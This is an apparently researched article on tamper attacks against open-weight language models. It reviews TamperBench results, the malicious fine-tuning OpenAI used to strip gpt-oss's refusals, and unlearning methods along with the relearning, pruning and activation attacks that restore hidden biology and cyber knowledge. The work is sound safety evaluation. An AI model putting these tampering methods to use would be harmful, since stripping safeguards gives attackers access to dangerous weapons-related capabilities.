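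In the current version of TamperBench, the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B both refuse 10% of harmful requests on average after malicious tampering. The post-trained model's answers are slightly more specific (4.82 versus 4.78 out of 5) and slightly more convincing (4.75 versus 4.71). Hossain and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model better at following instructions in general, and that this ability remains after tampering. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the post-trained version refuses less often than the base version (12% versus 20%), and the difference in specificity is larger than in the 8B model (4.71 versus 4.33).

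The Qwen3 results are more mixed. At 4 billion weights, the post-trained model still refuses more often after tampering than the base model (15% against 9%), which looks like a small but real remnant of its safeguards. At 8 billion, the refusal rates are 11% and 10%, and the post-trained model scores lower mainly because its answers are a little worse.

Small models can also look resistant because they write less useful answers. The smallest Qwen3 base model has a lower average malicious score than the largest (0.76 versus 0.84), even though the two refuse about equally often (12% and 10% of the time).

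Starting scores can also be low because a model is incoherent, not because it refuses. In the earlier version of the study, the untampered base model of Mistral-7B scored 0.33, about half the score of the post-trained one, and so appeared to be much safer. But in the sample of ten answers, it refused only one request and produced incoherent text for four. The untampered post-trained Qwen3-4B refused five requests and was incoherent on the other five. Using these scores to test whether strong refusal predicts tamper resistance would therefore partly test whether incoherence predicts it.

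### When every model ends near the ceiling

Starting StrongREJECT scores probably correlate only weakly with worst-case scores among the six larger undefended models, because the worst-case scores barely differ. The correlation would be weak even if baseline strength and tamper resistance were closely related.

A correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies in the sample, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. For example, if every student scores between 86 and 90 on an easy exam, last year's grades will be poor predictors of this year's, even if last year's grades reflect real differences in knowledge. Luck accounts for much of the small variation that remains.

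A short calculation shows how severe the problem is. Suppose the models' true worst-case scores have a standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and measurement adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. Even a perfect predictor of the true scores would then have an expected correlation with the measured scores of only about

$$r_{\text{limit}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

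If both standard deviations are 0.01, which would produce roughly the spread from 0.86 to 0.90 that TamperBench found, the limit on the correlation is 0.71. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so even a perfect predictor would fail the test more than half the time. The values of 0.01 are assumed, but any plausible values give similar results.

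The two versions of TamperBench give some evidence that heavier tampering shrinks real differences between models. The earlier version used 64 harmful examples for the LoRA attack, and in jailbreak-tuning it mixed 2% harmful data with harmless data. The current version uses 1,350 examples for each attack, all harmful. With the smaller budgets, worst-case scores for five of the six larger models ran from 0.82 to 0.91, a spread of 0.09. With the larger budgets, the scores of all six fell within 0.04 of each other. The gap in refusals between the post-trained Qwen3-8B and its base version shrank from seven percentage points to one. For Llama-3-8B, where the base version had refused four points more often, the gap disappeared. Other details also changed between versions, including the range of settings searched, so this isn't a controlled comparison of budgets.

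By definition, a model's final harm score equals its starting score when there is no tampering, so the correlation between the two across models is 1. With unlimited tampering, every model reaches the ceiling and the correlation falls toward zero. Researchers can't tell from either extreme whether strong refusals last longer. They need scores at intermediate tampering budgets, or the budget at which each model crosses a fixed level of harm. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, takes measurements throughout fine-tuning for this reason.

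Models also differ more under gentler tampering. In the earlier version of TamperBench, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 0.34 under harmless fine-tuning, and the versions of Llama-3-8B scored between 0.41 and 0.62. A developer worried about accidents could reasonably ask whether refusal tests at release predict that ranking. Under deliberate attacks at TamperBench's full strength, the models differed too little to rank meaningfully, and even those with good refusal scores had little protection.

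### What developers test before release

If a capable attacker can remove a model's refusals, a developer deciding whether to publish its weights needs to know what the model can do without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the most detailed public test of this kind, in which OpenAI tampered with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. They point out that developers of other open models had estimated possible harm from how often their models refused unsafe prompts, and that these refusal rates apply only to the version the developer released.

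They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. First, they trained gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, but it kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it further to maximize its ability in biology and in cybersecurity.

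On one biology test, refusals hid much of what gpt-oss could do. The test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released model scored about 0% because it refused, while the tampered version scored higher than the experts. On other biology tests, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, refusals had little effect on the released model's scores, and even the tampered version scored below the experts.

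In cybersecurity, by contrast, gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training produced no clear improvement. Every model OpenAI tested in its simulated networks scored 0% without hints. A model can thus have strong refusals in one field and none in another, and a single refusal score averages over the difference.

OpenAI also tested a mild ignorance-based safeguard. Before pre-training gpt-oss, it had roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had made no visible difference.

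OpenAI based its decision to release the model on these tests of ability. Its internal policy sets a threshold called High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tampered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The tampered model also scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly every test. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model matched or came close to the released version of gpt-oss.

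Wallace and colleagues didn't tamper with the competing models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which if anything strengthens the case for releasing it. Other limitations weaken that case. The training sets were small and the tools simple, so a well-funded attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did. The researchers also warn about judging each release against the models already available, because a long series of small increases in capability could eventually give everyone access to dangerous abilities.

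More recently, Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it finished testing. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives July 30 as the release date.

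Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for an open-weight release. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models provide, which the company took as evidence that release would add little risk. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, the research group FAR.AI, which also contributed to TamperBench, tested for dangerous abilities in the same fields.

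Both companies assumed that refusals would fail and measured what happened afterward. This approach is sensible for their purpose, and TamperBench's results support it. The OpenAI test also extends the evidence to a model about 15 times the size of the largest in TamperBench's main comparison. But neither company set out to find how much tampering the refusals could withstand, so their tests can't show whether gpt-oss or Inkling was more resistant than its competitors, or whether the model's refusal score at release would have predicted that.

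Attackers have since proved the companies' assumption correct. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release, and that thousands of such versions of advanced open-weight models are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

No common rule requires developers to run tests of this kind, so a developer can publish only a refusal score for the unmodified model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model openly. The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models so they can test what a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning.

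## Unlearned knowledge and how fast it returns

OpenAI and Thinking Machines measured what their models could do without refusals. Unlearning aims to reduce that capability. An unlearned model also has a safety score at release, usually its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, but this score poorly predicts how quickly the unlearned knowledge returns.

### What a score near chance can mean

Unlearning starts with a *forget set* of text about the unwanted subject and a *retain set* of text the model should still handle well. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, runs ordinary training backward on the first while continuing it on the second. It lowers

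$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

which makes the hazardous text less likely and the other text more likely, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, works on the model's internal signals instead. For each token $t$ of hazardous text, it pushes the signal $h(t)$ at a chosen layer toward a fixed random vector by lowering

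$$\sum_t \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is the random vector and $c$ sets its length. A second term keeps the signals for other text close to their original values. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up.

Either method can lower WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 25%, the same as guessing. But neither formula measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights, so the knowledge could have been either removed or suppressed.

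Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. Suppose governments had founded the World Health Organization in 1949 instead of 1948. A model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. If unlearning truly removes the date, nobody should be able to tell the two models apart afterward, except by random differences in training. In symbols,

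$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Knowledge that fails this test can still be hard to recover. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, define a model's *relearn margin* as the smallest change to its weights that brings the unwanted output back. Two models that both score 25% can have very different margins.

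Researchers can't compute the mutual information for a real model, but they can look for traces of the knowledge. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 398 public models that had unlearned facts about made-up authors. They took questions a model no longer answered, translated the model's intermediate signals into words, and checked whether the author's name was among the ten strongest candidates. In 85% of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model that had never seen the authors. One of the eight unlearning methods trains the model to say it doesn't know. In the median model from that method, the names were as accessible internally as in the original model, so the training had taught it to decline but left the knowledge in place.

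Rephrasing a question can also expose hidden knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several connected facts often recover more of it than direct questions do. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, concludes that no method it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

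### Eight methods before and after tampering

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model per method, at even intervals during the training. They then picked the best version from each method using an unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25},$$

where $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $U$ is a weighted average of three utility tests, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. A score of 1 means that accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to chance and utility didn't suffer at all.

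The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy before tampering and after whichever kind of tampering raised it most. Fluency is a grade for longer written answers on the MT-Bench test, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | What it does | Before | After | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | Makes hazardous text less likely | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
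| RMU | Scrambles internal signals on hazardous text | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | RMU under simulated attacks on the signals | 32% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | Makes the signals resemble random noise | 29% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | Imitates a model ignorant of the subject | 24% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | Turns the signals away from their old direction | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |
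| PB&J | Projects out signals that hazardous answers use | 31% | 64% | 0.78 |

Seven of the eight models regained more than 30 percentage points. ELM scored lowest before tampering and highest after it, matching the tampered original model. RMU and RR both started at 26% but finished nine points apart.

The knowledge also came back quickly. Che and colleagues state that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their appendix lists some runs with up to 50 steps and 400 examples, so a few of the highest scores may have taken longer than the stated limits. This discrepancy doesn't affect the most telling result, which is that a single step on 64 non-hazardous examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One adjustment of the weights can't plausibly teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have been there already.

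TAR was the exception, gaining only eight points. But its fluency grade was 0.12, against 0.78 for the original model, and Che and colleagues describe it as often struggling with basic fluency. Poor fluency doesn't fully explain the small gain, because the GradDiff model was just as incoherent and its accuracy still rose to 67%. TAR's training therefore seems to have slowed relearning, but resistance counts only if the model stays useful, and no developer would accept this loss of fluency.

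### A correlation from eight models

If more complete unlearning at release meant more resistance to tampering, low "before" scores would go with low "after" scores, so the two columns would be positively correlated. The correlation can be calculated from the table.

Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be a method's accuracy before and after tampering, in percent. The averages over the eight methods are $\bar{x} = 27.625$ and $\bar{y} = 61.25$. ELM is 3.625 below the first average and 9.75 above the second, and the product of these deviations is about −35.3. Adding up such products for all eight methods gives

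$$\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y}) = -34.25.$$

The squared deviations add up to 57.875 for the scores before tampering and 835.5 for the scores after it. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{-34.25}{\sqrt{57.875 \times 835.5}} \approx -0.16.$$

Without TAR, the three sums are −23.4, 57.7 and 106.9, and the correlation is −0.30. Taken at face value, both figures mean that models with less apparent knowledge at release were slightly easier to restore.

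These correlations shouldn't be taken at face value. TAR alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the scores after tampering. The correlation is −0.30 without TAR and +0.04 without both TAR and ELM. Even if the eight models were independent draws from a larger population, the usual 95% interval around the correlation for all eight, −0.16, would run from about −0.78 to +0.62, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. But the models aren't independent, because all eight come from the same Llama model and one method is a variant of another.

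Che and colleagues made the problem worse by selecting versions by their unlearning score, which rises as accuracy on WMDP-Bio falls. Every selected model therefore starts between 24% and 32%. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of 1.3 points on the same test, and the eight starting scores have a standard deviation of only 2.9 points, so about a fifth of their variance could be measurement noise. The later scores also have little room to differ, since six of the eight lie between 64% and 71%, close to the original model's level. The same range restriction affects TamperBench.

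A better test is possible because Che and colleagues released all 64 saved versions, including those from early in unlearning that still had much of their knowledge. Comparing versions from the same method would show whether further unlearning increases resistance, and comparing methods at the same starting accuracy would show how much other factors matter.

### Relearning from text that lacks the answers

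A rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy after fine-tuning on biology could also mean that the model learned new biology. Deeb and Roger designed a test to rule this out. They take a set of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and have the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining contains no information about the withheld facts, any that return must have been in the weights all along.

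The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Three sets of facts came from the model's pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The researchers set the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Even when they turned RMU up until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the withheld dates still came back.

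Two checks support this reading. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. They also deliberately hid birthdays in a model. They taught it the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then froze the first half and applied unlearning to the second. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

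The result was different for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. With the random birthdays and no freezing, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though it still recovered most of that accuracy after RMU. Facts added late may be stored less deeply and be easier to erase. Deeb and Roger used only one set of such facts, but their result suggests a problem with benchmarks that teach a model made-up facts and then have it unlearn them, including the one behind Song and colleagues' 398 models. These may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pre-training.

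The test can show that knowledge was hidden but can't prove that it is gone, because retraining on some facts might not release the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for general skills such as programming, because they don't divide into independent facts.

Retraining a model on text only loosely related to the knowledge it unlearned can bring that knowledge back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a Llama model on the Harry Potter books and then had it unlearn them. It answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After they retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger" again. They also retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, using public background text that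 didn't answer any test question. A language model graded the answers out of 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain set, and 6.2 after retraining.

Hu and colleagues found some evidence that a stronger baseline helps when a single method is applied to a single model. In the Harry Potter experiment, retraining recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning.

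A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that equal scores after unlearning can hide large differences in how readily knowledge returns. The researchers had a model memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" occurred one, three, five or seven times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair, so it scored 0% in every case. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, it completed the pair in 0% of tests if the pair had occurred once, 23% if three times, 97% if five times and 100% if seven times. How often the pair returned depended on how strongly the model had originally learned it. Lists of names are much simpler than biology, but dangerous facts also differ in how often they appear in pre-training text.

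How much knowledge appears to return also depends on the test. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but couldn't get it to complete sentences on the same subject. Some of the recovery figures in Che and colleagues' table may therefore overstate how useful the tampered models would be to someone who wanted written instructions.

### Methods from 2026

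McKinney and colleagues compared three unlearned versions of Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, that had closely matched scores on WMDP-Bio. One was made with their method, K-FADE, which searches for the weight change that most suppresses the forget set for a given disturbance to the model's other outputs. The other two were published versions made with ELM and RMU. The original model scored 64.3%, and the K-FADE, ELM and RMU versions scored 30.1%, 29.8% and 30.4%, differences well within the measurement error.

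After 200 steps of full fine-tuning, nearly all the lost accuracy returned. Even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text restored the ELM and RMU models to the original level. K-FADE withstood the unrelated text better but failed against biology text. Three models with practically the same score thus differed in how well they withstood accidental tampering, and none withstood a more targeted attempt. McKinney and colleagues state that K-FADE doesn't effectively defend open-weight models and that pushing a model toward random guessing is a poor measure of unlearning.

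K-FADE offers a repair that takes little computation. Adding the weight change from unlearning to the fine-tuned model suppresses much of the knowledge again. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights, but it doesn't help after an open release, because an attacker has no reason to apply the repair.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report methods that survive relearning better. They used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B, starting from RMU and from MLP Breaking, which makes certain layers' outputs on hazardous text differ from the original ones. They added two techniques to each, CIR and their own MCU, which steer unlearning away from the most prominent patterns in the model's internal signals. The table gives their results for the computer-security part of WMDP. The original model scored 57.6%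 on this part and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
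| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |

The scores of MLP Breaking with MCU and MLP Breaking with both additions differed by 0.1 points before retraining and 20.4 points after it. The more resistant model also kept more of its general ability, so its resistance didn't come from damage to that ability, as TAR's did. The RMU variant with the highest score before retraining had the lowest score after it.

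The correlation between the two columns is +0.44, compared with −0.16 in Che and colleagues' table. It falls to +0.12 without MLP Breaking + CIR, whose starting score of 20.2% is well below the others'. With so few models, one entry can change the result, and neither table shows a dependable relationship.

Xiao and colleagues' best result is impressive, but it depended on combining MCU with CIR. On the biology part of WMDP, neither addition alone helped RMU much. RMU finished at 49.8% without them, 48.7% with MCU and 47.6% with CIR. More importantly, a method that passes this test can still fail a harder one. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of retraining settings against RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

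Two other reports of durable unlearning are harder to apply to dangerous knowledge. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tried to erase toxic language from small models. On GPT-2 Medium, their method REPO and representation rerouting started at nearly the same toxicity, 0.116 and 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, the scores rose to 0.169 and 0.438. The original model had scored only 0.281, so rerouting left it easier to make toxic than before. On the larger Gemma 2B, however, the order of the five methods barely changed, and REPO gave the lowest toxicity both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ten examples is a very light attack, and light attacks tend not to change how methods rank.

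*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes Update-Matched Unlearning, an addition to existing unlearning methods. It reduces relearning from both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model treated with it could still learn a new task. The treated models also showed less of the target knowledge before any fine-tuning. Their greater resistance therefore fits the idea that a better starting score predicts tamper resistance, but it could equally come from the addition itself.

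Song and colleagues' audit was better at predicting relearning. They fine-tuned a sample of their unlearned models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with more internal access to the forgotten names tended to recover more of the withheld facts, and faster. The audit could not predict which particular facts would return. Training models to do well on the audit improved their scores, but fine-tuning then brought back more of the knowledge than before.

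## Whether resistance to prompts and resistance to tampering are one trait

Song and colleagues' audit requires access to a model's internal signals. A developer might prefer to predict tamper resistance from something simpler, such as how well the model withstands jailbreaks. That would work if a single general robustness protected each model against every kind of attack. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) leans toward this view and presents tamper resistance as a key step toward wider robustness. The most direct evidence comes from the statistical half of Che and colleagues' study, which Casper co-authored.

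### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues tried 11 attacks on each of the 64 saved versions of the unlearned Llama model and on one published TAR model, 65 models in all. Five were input-space attacks, four found by automatic search and one written by hand. The other six were tampering attacks. Two changed the model's internal activations, one deleted some of its weights (*pruning*), and one fine-tuned it on harmless text. The last two, the *adversarial fine-tuning* attacks, fine-tuned it on biology text, one with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights.

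The score for each attack is the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy it causes. The scores form a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. If robustness were a single trait, a model with small rises in some columns would have small rises in all of them.

*Principal component analysis* measures how far a table like this departs from that pattern. If a tailor records the height, arm length and leg length of a thousand customers, one number for overall size captures most of the differences between them, because tall people mostly have long arms and long legs. A second number, for leg length relative to height, captures much of the rest. The analysis finds such numbers, called components, automatically. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the rows, and each later component captures as much as possible of the variation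 that remains.

Before the analysis, Che and colleagues subtracted each column's average and gave more weight to models that had unlearned well. If $A_{ij}$ is the rise in model $i$ under attack $j$, $\bar{A}_j$ the average of that column and $s_i$ the model's unlearning score, the analysis uses

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \sqrt{s_i}\,\left(A_{ij} - \bar{A}_j\right).$$

Three components explained 89% of the variation. The first separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. Che and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit a model through related mechanisms.

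The 89% is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. If all 11 attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain about 3/11 of the variation, or 27%. But the attacks didn't vary equally, and the researchers describe no rescaling of the columns. Suppose the rises had a standard deviation of 15 points for each adversarial fine-tuning attack and 4 points for each of the others, with no relationship between any of them. Three components would then explain

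$$\frac{15^2 + 15^2 + 4^2}{2 \times 15^2 + 9 \times 4^2} = \frac{466}{594} \approx 78\%.$$

These standard deviations are invented, but the measured effects are also unbalanced. In the best version from each unlearning method, the most effective prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points, while the most effective tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47. Adversarial fine-tuning might therefore stand out in the first component partly because its effects are large.

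Correlations avoid this problem because they ignore the size of the effects. The prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so a model that resisted one usually resisted the others. The tampering attacks correlated less, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by these correlations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning were placed next to the prompt attacks that don't use the model's gradients. The two forms of adversarial fine-tuning resembled each other less than the prompt attacks resembled the changes to activations, so even "resistance to adversarial fine-tuning" may not be a single trait.

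### What tampering reveals about prompts

Models that regained more knowledge under pruning, harmless fine-tuning or either of the two changes to activations did tend to regain more under the best of the five prompts too. This is the main evidence for a link. It is also useful to developers of closed models, because a tampering test might help them anticipate jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

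Che and colleagues tried to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would produce on a model, using results from a few other attacks. To make the test realistic, they fitted the prediction on some unlearning methods and checked it on a method they had left out. With four attacks as predictors, the best set of prompt attacks scored 0.77, and the best set that could also include tampering attacks scored 0.83. They report these scores as correlations ($r$) in the main text, but the matching chart in the appendix plots $R^2$, the share of variation explained. Including tampering added 6 percentage points to the variation explained if the scores are $R^2$, or about 10 if they are $r$.

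Part of that gain could come from having more sets to choose from. After holding out one of six prompt attacks (the five above and a private one), only 5 sets of four are possible. Adding six kinds of tampering raises that to 330, and the best of 330 will tend to beat the best of 5 even if the extra attacks add little information. In the paper, all five of the best sets of three attacks also included tampering. But 200 of the 220 possible sets do, so five sets drawn at random would all include tampering about 60% of the time.

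Che and colleagues argue that their test, if anything, understates how useful tampering is for predicting prompt attacks. The two most effective prompt attacks correlated at 0.88, so one was easy to predict from the other, but a future jailbreak may resemble existing ones much less. This argument is reasonable, though the data can't confirm it. Tampering results didn't consistently help when the goal was to predict the average prompt attack instead of the worst one.

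A harder check used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew about. The correlations were weaker, but results from pruning and harmless fine-tuning still tracked the attack's success. The researchers also tried to predict results on the institute's own biology test. Scores on that test correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64, and after the researchers removed this overlap, most kinds of tampering predicted little, with pruning and harmless fine-tuning again the exceptions. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering results can help predict the success of new attacks on the same task, but not necessarily on new tasks.

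### Adversarial fine-tuning stands apart

The better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompts on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat the institute's private attack on 60. Fine-tuning also took little compute, with no run longer than 50 steps, while the automatic searches for prompts ran the model between 630 and 25,600 times.

This makes adversarial fine-tuning a good way to get a cautious estimate of what prompts could extract. It doesn't by itself show that the two kinds of resistance are separate traits, because a stronger attack could raise every model's score further and still leave the models in the same order. The relevant test is whether the order changes.

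The results for the best version from each method suggest that resistance to prompts and resistance to tampering are at least partly separate traits. ELM fits a single trait, since it was the most vulnerable to both kinds of attack, regaining 14 points under the best prompt and 47 under the best tampering. RMU and its variant with LAT were the next most vulnerable to prompts, regaining 8 and 7 points, but under tampering they regained 31 and 32, less than any other method except TAR. Representation rerouting regained only 2 points under prompts but 40 under tampering. A developer who chose between RMU and rerouting by their resistance to prompts would therefore have picked the one more vulnerable to tampering. The comparison covers only eight methods, and differences of a few points could be noise, but the 9-point gap between RMU and rerouting under tampering is fairly large.

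### Nine models trained to refuse

The results above all concern unlearned knowledge. Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine published variants of the same Llama model, including eight built to refuse harmful requests and one built to comply with every request. They used the StrongREJECT grader to score the variants' answers to harmful requests.

Three components explained 96% of the variation, and all 11 attacks had positive weights in the first. This first component looks more like a single trait than the one for the unlearned models did. But nine models can differ from their average in at most eight independent directions, so three components would explain much of the variation whether or not resistance is a single trait. The ninth model may also have contributed to the pattern, because it complied with most requests from the start and no attack could raise its score much.

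Success rates for several kinds of tampering had correlated clearly with those for prompt attacks on the unlearned models, but the correlation didn't reliably appear in these nine models. This result is close to uninformative, because with nine models a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time. The success of tampering did correlate with that of Cascade, a private attack by the company Haize Labs that uses a conversation of several turns, which points toward a link. Adversarial fine-tuning again matched or beat the five ordinary prompt attacks on every model except the one built to comply.

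### How far one family of models can go

The 65 unlearned models sound like a much better sample than nine, but all of them descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and eight successive versions from one training run have a great deal in common. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points aren't independent and use their $p$-values only as a rough guide. A standard formula for clustered data shows how much this can matter. If $n$ models come in groups of $m$, and models in a group correlate at $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

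$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 64 models in groups of eight with $\rho = 0.8$, that is about 10. The value of 0.8 is assumed, but a high one is likely, since neighbouring versions differ only by a little more unlearning.

The models also share a starting point, which affects how they fail under attack. Chang and colleagues compared jailbreak success rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of their small models. The rates correlated at 0.984 on average when the two models came from the same pre-training run, and at 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, across 20 open-weight models from three families, a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two were more alike internally. Relationships between attacks in one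 Llama model's descendants may therefore be partly specific to that Llama model.

An early saved version has unlearned little, so no attack can restore much, while a late version has more hidden knowledge for every attack to restore. The amounts restored by different attacks can therefore rise and fall together as unlearning progresses, even without any shared robustness. This is a form of the built-in link between a starting score and the change from it. Giving less weight to poorly unlearned models reduces the effect but probably doesn't remove it.

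Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis across model families. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, comes closest because it covers three families, but none of its nine attacks works through the prompt alone. HarmBench, a widely used test of refusals, covers only prompts. In TamperBench, models with 7 or 8 billion weights resisted changes to their activations much better than they resisted harmful fine-tuning. That alone doesn't show separate traits, because the models could rank in the same order under both attacks even if one is milder.

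*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence from outside the Llama family that the two traits are separate. The researchers pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They gave others ordinary pre-training followed by representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking. Before any attack, the two safeguards suppressed the knowledge about equally well. The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, while rerouting quickly failed even under harmless fine-tuning. But rerouting worked better when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The filtered models used the passage to answer correctly, and the rerouted models mostly didn't.

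Each safeguard was therefore strong where the other was weak, which is hard to explain if resistance is a single trait. However, the passage test is an unusual prompt because it gives the model new knowledge instead of eliciting what it already has. On more conventional prompt attacks, filtering did better on average against automatically optimised prompts, and rerouting did better when the prompt contained worked examples. Resistance to prompts may itself have more than one part, even though it looked uniform among the Llama models.

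### Adversarial prompts and plain requests

Refusing plain requests is different from resisting adversarial prompts, so even a strong link between jailbreak resistance and tamper resistance wouldn't show that baseline refusal strength predicts tamper resistance. The models that Chang and colleagues trained all tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to comply under the strongest jailbreaks. Plain requests were therefore a poor way to distinguish the models, and most of the differences appeared between these extremes.

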